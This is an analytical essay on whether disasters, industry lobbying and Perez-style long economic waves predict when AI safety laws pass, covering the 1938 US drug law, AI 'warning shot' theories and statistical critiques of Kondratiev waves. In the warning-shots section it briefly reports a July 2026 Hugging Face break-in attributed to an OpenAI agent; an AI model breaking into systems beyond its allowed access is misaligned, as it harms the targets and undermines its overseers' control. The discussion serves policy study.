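The American drug law of 1938 helps separate the effect of a reforming government from the effect of a disaster, because the government took office four years before the disaster. Franklin Roosevelt became president in March 1933, near the bottom of the Depression, with large Democratic majorities. That June, Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a doctor, introduced a bill that federal officials had drafted to replace the drug law of 1906. That law dealt with adulterated products and false labels but did not require companies to show that their medicines were safe.

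Makers of patent medicines fought the bill, as did newspapers that depended on their advertising. Its sponsors rewrote it several times. In 1936 it came close to passing, but the House and the Senate could not agree on which agency should police drug advertisements.

In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug for infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had checked the mixture's taste, smell and appearance but not its toxicity. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration had no power to act against a medicine for being unsafe. It could seize the stock only because Massengill had called the product an "elixir", which meant that it should contain alcohol, and it contained none.

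Roosevelt signed the new law in June 1938. After the deaths, Congress had added to the bill a requirement that companies give the government evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, and officials could refuse permission.

Four years of crash, slump and reforming government were therefore not enough to pass the law, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a turning point makes safety laws easy to pass. Share prices fell steeply again in late 1937, but that probably doesn't explain why the law passed, since the bill had already failed in the depths of the Depression. The bill came so close in 1936 that it might have passed eventually without the poisoning, but it is much harder to imagine the duty to prove safety beforehand without it.

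Regulation can also follow a disaster without a reforming government, as it did when a Conservative government passed the railway law after Armagh. Johnson's reforming government passed the car law of 1966, though no single disaster prompted it. The safest conclusion from 1938 is that reformers may need a disaster to pass a strong version of a bill that a powerful industry is resisting.

Leicht made a similar forecast for AI in an April 2025 interview with Pethokoukis, *The political economy of AI* (2025). He said that if AI caused visible harm under Trump, Democrats could turn it into a winning message and would then pass very restrictive policy. He expected the law to depend on the kind of harm, with job losses leading to limits on commercial use of AI and misuse leading to checks before a model's release. Democrats have since won Congress but not the presidency, and the incidents of 2026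 have been less harmful than a poisoning. On this account, a forecaster should watch for a lethal accident with a clear cause and for who controls the White House when it happens.

### An industry that grows into a lobby

Crashes and accidents might matter less than how big an industry has become. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes regulation as a race between learning about a technology's harms and the growth of the industry's political influence. People learn what harm a technology does mostly by using it, but use also makes the industry larger and gives it more influence over politicians. By the time a legislator knows the right rule, the industry may be strong enough to stop it.

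Callander, an economist at Stanford, says an industry's political power depends on how many votes it can deliver, how sympathetic the public is, how much money it has and where its voters live. Samuel Insull built up votes and public sympathy by selling shares to his customers. Callander cites the cryptocurrency industry, the largest political donor in the 2024 American elections, as a warning. To keep market power from becoming political power, he suggests that Congress could create an AI agency early, or keep the richest parts of the industry separate from the parts that employ the most people.

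*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the experts Governor Newsom consulted after his veto, also warns that policy windows do not stay open indefinitely, and cites internet governance as a lesson. The American record supports this better than the European one, because Congress has never passed a general law on the dangers of online platforms, whereas the EU and Britain passed theirs when the companies were at their largest.

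The older cases are harder to reconcile with Callander's argument. Both houses of Congress voted unanimously for car safety bills when car makers were among the biggest companies in the country. Railway companies were far stronger in 1889 than in 1840. An industry can lose public sympathy while its wealth is still growing, and its members can disagree, as the railways did over brakes.

Something similar happened in AI in September 2026, when Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that the window was open "for now". He also backed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to support, and gave the recent jump in capabilities as the reason. Newsom then signed two of them (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through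 2026 midterms and beyond*). SB 813 requires a state agency to approve independent organisations that will assess new models, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. Neither contains the shutdown requirement of the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. He signed both several weeks before AI shares reached their record, so a crash did not prompt either one.

OpenAI's change of position does not prove Callander wrong, since a strong lobby may shape a law instead of stopping it. Insull also asked for regulation, because he preferred a state commission to public ownership. Lehane wants rules that apply only to a handful of the richest laboratories, and would prefer that Congress set the requirements for outside assessment. Callander hoped for a politically divided industry, and the signs to watch are whether the largest developers keep disagreeing in public, where their new data centres bring jobs,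 and how much their political funds spend.

### Warning shots in AI

Researchers who worry about catastrophic AI use "warning shot" for a limited disaster, or a near miss, that would persuade governments to act. Nuclear power is the usual model. After the Chernobyl reactor spread fallout across Europe in April 1986, governments adopted two treaties within five months, working through an international agency that already had the experts and lawyers. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979, which released little radiation and harmed no other country, brought stricter American rules but no treaty.

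*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) lists the conditions for a successful warning. The event would have to come early enough, make a strong impression, happen suddenly and surprise people. People would also have to blame AI for it and want less AI afterwards, and a policy would have to be ready. A pandemic started with AI's help would not meet the blame condition, because investigators might never learn how the germ arose, and people might also want more AI to fight the disease. Attacks on power or water supplies might lead mainly to spending on AI defences. The authors want a halt to the most advanced AI development, so their standard for a successful warning is higher than most legislators' would be.

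By these criteria, the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was a strong warning in some ways but not others. It was sudden, bills were available, and OpenAI settled the question of blame by admitting that its own agent was responsible. But nobody was hurt, and most voters lost nothing.

A warning might also fail to change how companies behave. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models developers racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Each developer weighs deploying first against following, and because a catastrophe would harm the leader and the follower equally, that harm doesn't affect the choice. A warning that makes everyone expect a worse catastrophe therefore barely slows the race. It can even speed it up if each developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. The result would change only if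 a disaster were bad enough to bring in legal liability or rules for sharing the winnings.

The conclusion depends on an accident costing every company the same. A smaller accident would usually hurt the company responsible more than its rivals, through lawsuits and lost customers, so the cost would not cancel out. Even if the model is right, it strengthens the case for legislation, because companies would have little reason to slow down on their own.

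*Warning shots*, a 2026 essay, argues that AI regulation does not require a catastrophe first. Most past disasters did not threaten politicians personally, but an AI that could kill everyone would, so politicians who understood this would treat it like the threat of war. A reader replied that most people's beliefs about such things are emotional and rarely change without a vivid experience. The AI laws of 2024 to 2026 partly support the essay, because no deaths were needed to pass them. But most of what they require is paperwork, so they are weak evidence of what politicians would do if they feared for their lives.

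People also disagree about what counts as a warning. In the discussion of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, one reader relayed the point that calling something a "warning shot" is a conclusion, not an observation, so what alarms one person is a minor bug to another. Another reader quoted a passage that gave COVID-19 as an example, since many Americans came out of the pandemic more hostile to vaccines.

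LaCasse cites people familiar with the negotiations who said that the bill Cruz, Klobuchar and John Thune were discussing in September 2026 owed most to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, rather than to an accident. Coxon had warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. If those people were right, an insider's testimony can start serious talks, though in this case it did not finish them.

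Since the election, Congress has gained something like the organised group that Birkland thought a focusing event needs. On 19 November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, citing the July break-in as a reason, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*. They plan to gather developers, independent experts and officials soon after each serious incident, brief other members and bring bills to the floor. The next such incident will be the caucus's first real test, and a forecaster should look at whether Republicans outside the caucus sign on to a bill in the following weeks and whether that bill would still bind companies after news coverage fades.

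## Whether long waves exist

The comparison of laws with crashes relied on Perez's crash years, and those crashes certainly happened. But predicting the next turning point requires the sequence of boom, crash and rebuilding to repeat at fairly regular intervals. For a century, economists have debated whether such regular cycles, known as long waves, exist. They have found long swings in prices before 1930, disputed signs of similar swings in output, and no dependable rhythm in the arrival of major innovations.

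### From Kondratiev to Perez

Nikolai Kondratiev ran an institute in Moscow that studied business cycles. In the mid-1920s he published an analysis of prices, interest rates, wages, trade and production, mainly for Britain, France and the United States. He concluded that capitalist economies had gone through two and a half waves since about 1790, with peaks around 1810–17, 1870–75 and 1914–20.

Goldstein writes in *The Long Wave Debate 1* that Kondratiev attributed long waves to investment. Railways, canals and factories last for decades, and companies replace them in bursts. A burst uses up savings and makes borrowing expensive, which ends the upswing. In the slump that follows, capital becomes cheap again, and another burst can begin.

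Leon Trotsky, the Bolshevik leader, agreed that capitalism had gone through long periods of faster and slower growth but denied that they were cycles. He thought they came from events outside the economy, such as wars, revolutions and the opening of new continents. Kondratiev replied that the economic upswing itself led countries to fight over markets and to open new ones. This matters for forecasting because, if Trotsky was right, nothing inside the economy makes the next period start on schedule.

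In *Business Cycles* (1939), Joseph Schumpeter explained economic cycles mainly by innovation. An entrepreneur introduces something new, imitators crowd in, investment rises, and older firms lose their markets. Later researchers tested a claim attributed to him, that major innovations cluster about every fifty years. In *Long Waves*, a review of the field, Silverberg (2003) points out that Schumpeter never made this claim. Schumpeter wrote that "there is nothing in the working of our model to point to periodicity", though he used a scheme of three cycles, one about fifty years long, in the rest of the book.

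Perez kept Schumpeter's interest in innovation but defined a surge as the spread of a technology, whereas Kondratiev's wave is a movement in economic statistics. New industries are too small at first to affect national output, so a surge can begin while the economy as a whole is doing badly. She dates the start of the computing surge to 1971, and productivity growth slowed for years afterwards.

### How a trend can create a wave

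The standard tool for finding cycles is spectral analysis, which treats a series of figures as a sum of regular waves and measures how much of the variation comes from waves of each length. It works only if the average and variability of the series stay roughly constant over time. Output grows, and this growth appears in the results as part of one very long wave that hides any smaller one. Researchers therefore have to estimate the growth trend and remove it first.

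The choice of trend can create a cycle. If a country's output starts at 100 and grows by 1% a year for 25 years, then by 3% a year for another 25, a researcher who assumes steady growth will fit a single rate of about 2% to the whole period.

| Year | Actual output | Fitted trend | Gap between output and trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 89 | 13% above |
| 10 | 110 | 108 | 2% above |
| 25 | 128 | 145 | 12% below |
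| 40 | 200 | 195 | 2% above |
| 50 | 268 | 238 | 13% above |

The country had one change of pace and no cycle, but the gap shrinks, turns negative and recovers, which looks like a fifty-year wave from one peak to the next. The wave disappears if the researcher lets the trend bend in year 25. However, a trend that can bend often enough will also absorb a real wave, so the researcher cannot tell from the figures alone which trend is right.

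Kondratiev used different kinds of trend for different series. Goldstein's *The Long Wave Debate 3* lists Kondratiev's equations, which include a straight line for the wages of English farm workers and a cubic curve for the wages of cotton workers. The economist George Garvy complained in 1943 that Kondratiev had never made clear what his trends stood for. Kondratiev's colleague D. I. Oparin had already extended some of the series into the 1920s and fitted new trends to them, which changed the timing and size of the waves.

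### Averages and short records

After removing the trend, Kondratiev replaced each year's figure with the average of the nine years around it, to smooth out ordinary business cycles. Eugen Slutsky, a statistician at Kondratiev's institute, showed that averaging can produce waves from random numbers, which economists call the Slutsky effect. The averages for neighbouring years share eight of their nine figures, so a few high numbers in a row keep the average high for years.

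The length of these false waves depends on *r*, the correlation between neighbouring values. If the values are normally distributed, the series rises through its average once every 2π/arccos(*r*) years. Independent random numbers have an *r* of 0, which gives a wave of 4 years. One round of nine-year averaging raises *r* to 8/9 and lengthens the wave to about 13 years. A second round lengthens it to 33 years, and a fourth to 48.

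Kondratiev averaged only once, so the Slutzky effect alone does not explain his fifty-year waves. But economic figures are not independent of one another, and Garvy argued that unusually large business cycles could distort the averages enough to create the illusion of longer cycles. Silverberg thinks repeated averaging did mislead Brian Berry, who reported long waves in 1991.

The shortage of data is a harder problem. Two centuries contain only about four fifty-year waves, and a few wars or slumps at the right times could produce that many by chance. Casper van Ewijk, who tested for long waves in 1982, said that only waiting another century or two would solve this.

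### Tests on prices

The evidence for long waves is strongest in prices. Van Ewijk applied spectral analysis to prices in Britain, France, Germany and the United States from 1770 to 1930 and found a wave of 50 to 60 years in each country. The wave disappeared when he extended the data to 1977. Prices had peaked around the Napoleonic Wars and the First World War, which suggests that governments' war spending explains much of the pattern. Even a real wave in prices would be weak evidence for or against Perez's theory, because a new technology can spread whether prices are rising or falling.

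Oparin found in the 1920s that the waves in wages and foreign trade disappeared once he allowed for changes in prices. Kondratiev found waves in only 11 of his 21 production and consumption series. Garvy re-examined the production series that seemed to support Kondratiev and concluded that they did not.

In a 1940 review of Schumpeter's book, the economist Simon Kuznets argued that establishing long waves required both showing that fluctuations of about fifty years recurred at roughly the same time across important parts of the economy and identifying what caused them to recur. He thought Schumpeter had done neither. He also objected that innovations arrive at irregular times and spread at very different speeds, which should blur a long wave rather than create one.

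### Tests on output

Later researchers had better figures for output, and their results depended heavily on their methods. Goldstein reviews the tests published up to 1984, including those by Alfred Kleinknecht, Van Ewijk, A. van der Zwan and Thomas Kuczynski. *"Structural" cycles in world economic growth*, a 2017 conference paper, adds a newer test and compares it with one by Andrey Korotayev and Sergey Tsirel.

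| Test | Data | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuczynski, 1978 | World production and trade, 1850–1976 | Spectral analysis | A cycle of about 60 years, possibly random |
| Van der Zwan, 1980 | US, British, German and world production, about 1850–1940 | Growth in each supposed phase, after removing a trend | No significant difference between phases |
| Kleinknecht, 1981 | National product of six European countries, about 1850–1969 | Average growth in each supposed phase | Faster growth in most upswings |
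| Van Ewijk, 1982 | British, French and US output, with British investment and trade, from about 1800 | Spectral analysis | No trace of a long wave |
| Bieshaar and Kleinknecht, 1984 | Production in 11 national series | Growth by phase, with dates fixed beforehand | Waves only since 1890, and none in Britain |
| Korotayev and Tsirel, 2010 | World GDP growth, 1870–2007 | Spectral analysis | A cycle of 52–53 years |
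| *"Structural" cycles*, 2017 | World GDP growth, 1871–2015 | Wavelet analysis | Irregular waves that match the usual dates |

In Kleinknecht's figures, British output growth alternates between fast and slow phases. It averaged 3.0% a year from 1850 to 1873, 1.4% to 1893, 2.0% to 1913, 0.8% to 1938 and 2.7% from 1950 to 1969. Goldstein objects that Kleinknecht, like several others, chose slightly different turning points for different countries. Starting each phase at a local low or high makes it easy to show this kind of alternation. When Kleinknecht and Hans Bieshaar fixed the dates in advance, they found evidence for less than two waves.

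Korotayev and Tsirel avoided choosing phases by hand, but their data cover only 137 years, or 2.6 waves of the length they found. Any result from so short a period depends heavily on the slump of the 1930s and the boom after 1945, each of which happened once.

Spectral tests also look for waves of a fixed length, a limitation that *Wavelet Estimation of Kondratieff Waves* discusses. Wavelet analysis lets the length and strength of a wave change over time, and it handles sudden shocks such as wars better. The 2017 paper used it to isolate movements in world growth lasting 32 to 64 years. A series of random numbers would also contain such movements, so the method can date long waves if they exist but cannot show that they do. The paper found a similar pattern with different dates when it used another filter.

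In 1966 the economist Clive Granger noticed that most economic series have a similar spectrum, in which slow movements are larger than fast ones and no particular cycle length stands out. Silverberg takes this to mean that economies fluctuate over periods of every length. On that view, researchers may find waves of about fifty years because their records are too short to show longer ones, which they would find with a thousand years of data.

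### Whether innovations come in clusters

Bunches of major innovations fifty years apart would support Perez even without a wave in output. In 1975 the German economist Gerhard Mensch reported such bunches during slumps, when companies can no longer profit from older products and have to try something new.

His results depended on which innovations he counted and how he dated them. Critics pointed out that his list of basic innovations included the zip but not the electronic computer or the contraceptive pill. He dated the diesel locomotive to 1934, while the economist Edwin Mansfield preferred 1913. Christopher Freeman and two colleagues at Sussex University redated the same set of innovations and found no sign that slumps had brought them about sooner.

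Kleinknecht tried other lists of innovations and found that new products did cluster in downswings. Solomos Solomou rejected the fifty-year pattern in 1986. Silverberg faults both men's tests for assuming that counts of innovations follow a normal distribution and for dividing the past into periods taken from the long-wave literature. Dividing it that way can pick out stretches that had many or few innovations by chance.

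In 2003, Silverberg and Bart Verspagen used a more suitable model, starting from a Poisson process, in which events happen independently at random moments. Even a Poisson process produces some crowded decades and some empty ones, but the variance of its yearly counts should equal their average. In the historical lists of innovations the variance was higher, even after they allowed for the general rise in innovation over time. So innovations cluster more than chance would produce, but they found no regular gap between clusters and no sign that one cluster made another more likely soon afterwards.

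Random innovation can produce long swings in the economy. In 1993 Silverberg and Doris Lehnert simulated an economy in which innovations arrived at random, at a constant average rate, and companies had to buy new machines to use them. Output showed large movements lasting 40 to 60 years, but without a fixed period. This is probably the best defence of long waves as a general idea. Because the period varies, counting fifty years from the last wave would be a poor way to predict the next.

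### Rosenberg and Frischtak's requirements

Even a convincing wave in the figures would not show that technology caused it. The economist Nathan Rosenberg (1994), in *Technological innovation and long waves*, accepts that growth varies over long periods but asks whether the variation is more than a sum of random events. Rosenberg and Frischtak (1983), in *Long Waves and Economic Growth*, set four requirements for a theory that innovation drives long waves: causality, timing, economy-wide effects and recurrence.

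To show causality, a theory must explain how innovation produces both the upswing and the downswing. Perez's sequence, from idle money to crash to new institutions, does this more fully than Schumpeter's account. Each step is plausible, but nobody has measured how much of an upswing each one accounts for. Upswings may also cause innovation, since the economist Jacob Schmookler found in patent data that inventors tend to follow rising demand.

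Perez gives good reasons why a technology takes decades to spread, but none that would make it take the same number of decades each time. The gaps between the start dates of her five surges are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years, which is more even than chance would usually make them. If the three middle dates had fallen at random between 1771 and 1971, all four gaps would have been 33 years or longer only about 4% of the time. But Perez picked her dates from many possible ones, in a field that already expected waves of about fifty years. Starting the computing surge with the transistor in 1947 instead of in 1971, for example, would cut the last gap to 39 years.

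Perez best meets the requirement of economy-wide effects, because a techno-economic paradigm by definition changes how other industries work. Studies of transport and energy networks support her to some extent. Nebojsa Nakicenovic and Arnulf Grübler found that major networks often took about 50 years to spread, and that successive networks were about 50 years apart. *Long Waves, Technology Diffusion, and Substitution* adds that the breaks between clusters of technologies are not sharp. The effect on national output may also come late. Silverberg and Lehnert found that innovation predicted productivity growth well, but only 20 to 30 years later.

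Recurrence requires each wave to lead to the next without help from accidents. Perez's explanation meets this requirement for the start of a surge, because investors put a mature industry's spare profits into something new, but not for the turning point, where the outcome depends on what governments decide. The evidence is also limited to four completed surges, and the fifth has already departed from the pattern with its two crashes and unfinished turning point.

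### The reply that totals hide structural change

Perez's defenders can answer that national totals are the wrong measure. If car makers expanded by exactly as much as carriage makers, stables and blacksmiths shrank, total output would stay the same, even though millions of people had changed jobs and cities had rebuilt their streets. Two technological revolutions can also overlap, so that growth from the old one hides the slow start of the new one.

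In their 2001 book *As Time Goes By*, Freeman and the Portuguese economist Francisco Louçã judged the statistical evidence for long waves unsatisfactory and proposed what they called reasoned history instead. They describe science, technology, the economy, politics and culture as partly independent systems, each changing at its own pace. Problems arise when these systems no longer fit together, as when a new technology needs skills or laws that a country does not yet have. The resulting phases recur because a similar process produces them each time, but they have no fixed length. BBVA OpenMind's *Culture, Values and the Long Waves of Capitalist Development* also argues that the history of economic change should include cultural values and social relations.

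The reply works well for claims about how technology spreads, but less well for claims about slumps and golden ages, because these concern the whole economy. If Perez is right that a turning point brings recession or weak growth and that a golden age brings wide prosperity, these effects should eventually appear in figures for output, jobs and incomes. Silverberg, who thinks Schumpeter's account is basically correct, warns that giving up on statistical tests would be a "retreat into metaphysics". Perez offers some such evidence, including figures on top incomes before 1929 and 2007, but two peaks in inequality are not enough to establish a cycle.

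*K-Waves, Technological Clustering, and Some of Its Implications* argues for a more modest position, that accepting that technology develops unevenly matters more than saving the idea of the wave. The evidence on clusters supports this. Perez's account would then remain a useful description of how bubbles form around new technologies, but it would not predict their timing.

### Dates chosen after the fact

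Goldstein compared the dates that 33 scholars had given to long waves and found remarkable agreement. But many of the scholars worked from the same price records, and most wrote after Kondratiev had published his dates, so their agreement is weaker evidence that long waves exist than it seems.

Scholars agree much less about the present. The 2017 paper lists several incompatible readings of the 2008 crisis. In one, it began the downturn of the fifth wave. In another, it ended the long downturn of the fourth, and in a third, the fifth wave's upswing was still going on. The paper's own results favoured the third view and contradicted Perez's dating. These scholars knew the same history and much of the same theory, so their disagreement suggests that long-wave theory is a poor guide to which phase of a wave the world is in at any given moment.

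A forecaster has to recognise a phase of a long wave while living in it. Historians can fairly point out that waves identified only afterwards may still be real, since they always name periods that way. Nobody in 1760 knew that the Industrial Revolution was starting.

Flexible dates and definitions also make long-wave theories hard to refute. Silverberg suspects that Schumpeter's version may have been unfalsifiable, because Schumpeter allowed any number of cycles of any length. Silverberg also writes that Andrew Tylecote, another long-wave writer, shows "extreme virtuosity" in explaining away exceptions. Perez's theory is easier to refute than either of theirs because she expects a major crash before every golden age. A technology that brought widely shared prosperity without a crash would be evidence against it, provided that she and her critics had agreed beforehand on what counts as a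 crash and as prosperity.

### Whether institutions only catch up

Silverberg also complains that writers in Perez's tradition describe institutions as resisting a new technology for a while, then adapting to the inevitable. If those writers are right, politics affects only how long the adjustment takes.

This is somewhat unfair to Perez. She was already asking researchers to study technology, society and institutions as one system at a 1983 conference, whose papers Bianchi, Bruckmann and colleagues collected in *Long Waves, Depression, and Innovation*. She thinks governments can choose very different futures for the same technology, as her example of mass production shows. But in her account, they make the important choices mostly after the crash.

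The history of safety law fits this poorly. Britain appointed railway inspectors before the railway mania, and California and New York passed AI laws while investment was still rising. Freeman and Louçã's account can accommodate such cases more easily because it treats politics as a partly independent system with its own pace. But the more independent politics is, the less useful a technological surge is for predicting when a law will pass.

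## Whether AI fits the pattern and what dates it would give

Even if surges recur roughly as Perez describes, a forecast for AI needs a starting date, and people who apply her theory disagree about which to use. Perez places AI late in the computing surge that began in 1971. Some analysts think AI has started its own surge, and others think it will break the pattern. Depending on the starting date, the turning point began 25 years ago or may not begin until the 2050s.

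### AI as a late part of the computing surge

Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, distinguishes a revolutionary technology from a technological revolution. She thinks AI will probably create some industries and destroy others, but she defines a technological revolution as a cluster of connected innovations, with a cheap input that every industry uses and a new infrastructure. AI depends on the internet, which depends on microprocessors, so she treats it as a possible third leap within the computing surge, after the personal computer and the internet.

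Her main comparison is with plastics. Chemical companies developed nylon, polystyrene and synthetic rubber in the 1930s, partway through the mass-production surge. The new materials spread into almost every industry, displaced skilled workers and ruined several countries that had exported natural materials. Yet nobody counts plastics as a separate revolution. Perez makes much the same point about electricity, which needed cheap steel for its equipment and cables.

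Another of her examples is less useful for forecasting. Bessemer steel appeared in the 1860s, midway through the railway surge, as a better material for rails and engines, and then became the basis of the next surge. Perez accepts that AI could do the same, and imagines a sixth revolution that combines AI with biotechnology and new materials. But an observer in 1865 could hardly have known whether steel was a late railway technology or the start of a new surge, and an observer of AI today has the same difficulty.

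The plastics comparison is also discouraging for supporters of safety law. In 1958 Congress passed a law on chemicals that could get into food, including from packaging. It did not pass a general law on the safety of industrial chemicals until 1976, nearly forty years after nylon came on the market. Both laws came well after the turning point of 1929–43.

The technology writer John Battelle agrees with Perez in *Is AI the “Big Bang” or Merely a “Turning Point”?* and explains why the question matters politically. Technology leaders benefit if governments believe that AI has opened a new age, because Perez expects the state to leave an industry alone in the early years of a surge. This is a reason to be wary of the claim when AI companies make it, though it doesn't make the claim false.

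### AI as the start of a new surge

*The AI Bubble Question*, by the analyst firm Creative Strategies, describes a scenario in which AI begins a sixth wave and is now in the speculative installation period. Michael Burnett, in *Understanding Technological Revolutions*, calls a sixth surge "arguably visible now". *Technological Revolution Cycles* dates the start to breakthroughs more than a decade ago in deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that underlies current AI. It expects a financial correction followed by a turning point.

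Perez's account gives this view some support. She argues that the old industries' spare profits fund each new surge, and Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have poured their profits into AI. The timing also fits, because her surges began 33 to 63 years apart, and one that began in 2012 or 2022 would have come 41 or 51 years after the last, which began in 1971.

If AI is a new surge, the computing surge must be over, or nearly over, without the golden age that Perez expects of every surge. Anyone who holds this view therefore also needs to date the golden age earlier, roughly as Ben Thompson does.

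### The dates each reading gives

The time from the start of a surge to its main crash was 22 years for the Industrial Revolution, 19 for railways, 18 for steel, 21 for mass production and 30 for computing, if the computing crash is dated to 2001. Adding the shortest, median and longest of these to a starting year for AI gives a range of forecast crash dates.

| Possible start of an AI surge | After 18 years | After 21 years | After 30 years |
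|---|---|---|---|
| 2007: Nvidia releases software for general computing on its graphics chips | 2025 | 2028 | 2037 |
| 2012: a neural network wins a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin | 2030 | 2033 | 2042 |
| 2017: Google researchers publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models | 2035 | 2038 | 2047 |
| 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 2040 | 2043 | 2052 |

Each starting year is defensible. Perez begins the computing surge with the announcement of Intel's microprocessor, which few people outside the industry noticed at the time. By that standard, 2012 is a better match than 2022, when AI drew wide public attention. One could argue for 2007 if the important event was the arrival of cheap computing power for AI.

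Forecasters can get the answer they want by choosing when the surge began. If the fall in AI shares in November 2026 were the crash of an AI surge, it would have come 14 years after a 2012 start or four years after a 2022 start, sooner than in any of Perez's surges. A forecaster who wanted it to fit the pattern would need a start between 1996 and 2008, and could choose 2007.

Five surges are also too few to establish the range. If the next interval comes from the same distribution as the previous five, it has a one in three chance of falling outside their range. So even someone sure that AI began a surge in 2012 should put only about two-thirds probability on 2030–42.

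Perez's own reading gives no date to wait for, since the turning point has been open since about 2001.

*很多人想简单了，未来可能经历多次AI泡沫* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives another timetable based on electricity. It argues that electrification went through two bubbles. Investors overbuilt power stations after 1882, and many electricity companies failed after the panic of 1893. Once enough homes had power, a second boom, in radios and appliances, ran until 1929. If AI followed the same timeline from 2022, its busts would come around 2033 and 2069. Counting from 2012 would put the first bust in 2023, when the AI investment boom was just beginning.

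### Why electric motors took forty years

Economists have a simpler theory of why general-purpose technologies spread slowly, and it does not depend on a crash. These are technologies that many industries can use, that keep improving, and that lead their users to invent things of their own. Steam power, electricity and computers are the standard examples. Much of the benefit comes only after users have reorganised their work, so a country can have the technology for decades before its productivity figures change.

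The economic historian Paul David made this argument about electric motors in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a nineteenth-century factory, one large steam engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. The whole shaft had to turn even if only one machine was working. Owners stacked machines on several floors to keep them close to the engine, and put up heavy buildings to support the shafts.

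When factories first bought electric motors, most of them replaced the steam engine with a big motor and kept the shafts and belts. That saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gain came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then switch off idle machines, build single-story factories, and arrange machines in the order of the work. Doing this properly required a new building, and few owners would abandon a working factory for one.

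Around 1900, nearly twenty years after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half only around 1920, and manufacturing productivity then grew quickly through the 1920s. Homes also adopted electricity slowly. According to Huxiu, 6% of American homes had electric light in 1901, while 12% had electric power in 1916 and 63% in 1927.

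The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied similar reasoning to AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish three stages, which are progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and the slow changes that organisations and laws must make before those products have much effect. A better model speeds up the first stage but does little for the last. They expect AI to take decades to spread, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because companies must test each of those uses carefully.

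They also warned that counts of users exaggerate how far AI had spread. In a survey they cited, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but the results implied that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures date from 2024, before companies released agents that can work alone for hours, so they are weak evidence of how much people use AI now.

A newer study supports the argument better. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) relays a report on more than 700 software firms whose developers wrote far more code with AI agents but did not ship more software. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), people still had to review the code, which absorbed the gain. These firms look like factory owners who bought a big motor but kept the shafts. They may not need twenty years to rebuild, though, since a company can change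 how it reviews code without putting up a new building.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI's pace will resemble that of past technologies. But their theory gives no reason to expect laws to pass at a particular moment, because it doesn't include a bubble or a turning point.

### Evidence that AI breaks the pattern

AI has reached people much faster than electricity did. The Irish Times put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in August 2025, less than three years after its launch, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) put its total at 1.2 billion. The investor Ruchir Sharma, in a *Foreign Affairs* essay summarised in Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), points out that steam, electricity and computers needed decades of work on railways, power grids and the internet before they had their full effect. AI, by contrast, appeared on screens around the world almost overnight.

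That speed is weaker evidence for a break than it seems. AI spread quickly because billions of people already had phones and internet connections from the computing surge, just as nylon spread through existing factories and shops. We would expect this if Perez is right that AI belongs to the computing surge.

A better reason to suspect that AI breaks the pattern is that customers are paying for it. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *'Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question.'*, had used Perez's theory to argue that AI was a bubble, because he thought spending was growing faster than revenue ever could. He changed his mind in early 2026, when Anthropic's revenue had doubled in two months and OpenAI was reportedly adding a billion dollars of annualised revenue every week. He also cited an estimate by JPMorgan's Michael Cembalest that private AI spending would exceed $700 billion that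 year, which is a larger share of the economy than the combined peak spending on the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, the interstate highways and several other public works.

The investor Paul Kedrosky, whom Thompson interviewed to test his new view, told him that AI was still a bubble. He said that every earlier building boom of this kind led to crashes, and that the AI boom is the first to combine loose credit, property, new technology and government policy. The pattern includes booms in useful technologies. American companies eventually abandoned about half the railway track they had laid at the peak of construction, but railways still made up about 62% of the value of the American stock market in 1900. Kedrosky also suspected that AI revenue would slow once most software engineers had adopted the tools.

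Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, give evidence both for and against AI fitting the pattern. Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms that needed a physical buildout. Three in four of these ended in a bust, with a median fall in share prices of 58% within three years of the peak. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service, so companies have not yet built ahead of demand as they did before past busts. But to cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years, revenue must grow 64% a year, to about 2.7 times its current level.

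It is hard to say how solid that revenue is. Sharma complains that large technology companies invest in AI developers, which then spend the money on the investors' services. He also expects leases and other commitments that do not appear as debt to grow by about $3 trillion over the next decade. AI Forecast Ledger quotes an October report that OpenAI's revenue was running $20 billion below an earlier projection. Still, the 143% figure would have to be badly wrong for AI to resemble the railways of 1847, whose revenue fell short of their promoters' promises from the start.

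An AI boom that ended without a crash would not be unique, since a quarter of Gildea's booms ended that way. It would still be a problem for Perez, who expects a crash before every golden age. Her claim is about whole surges and Gildea's figures are about single technologies, so both can be right if AI is only part of the computing surge.

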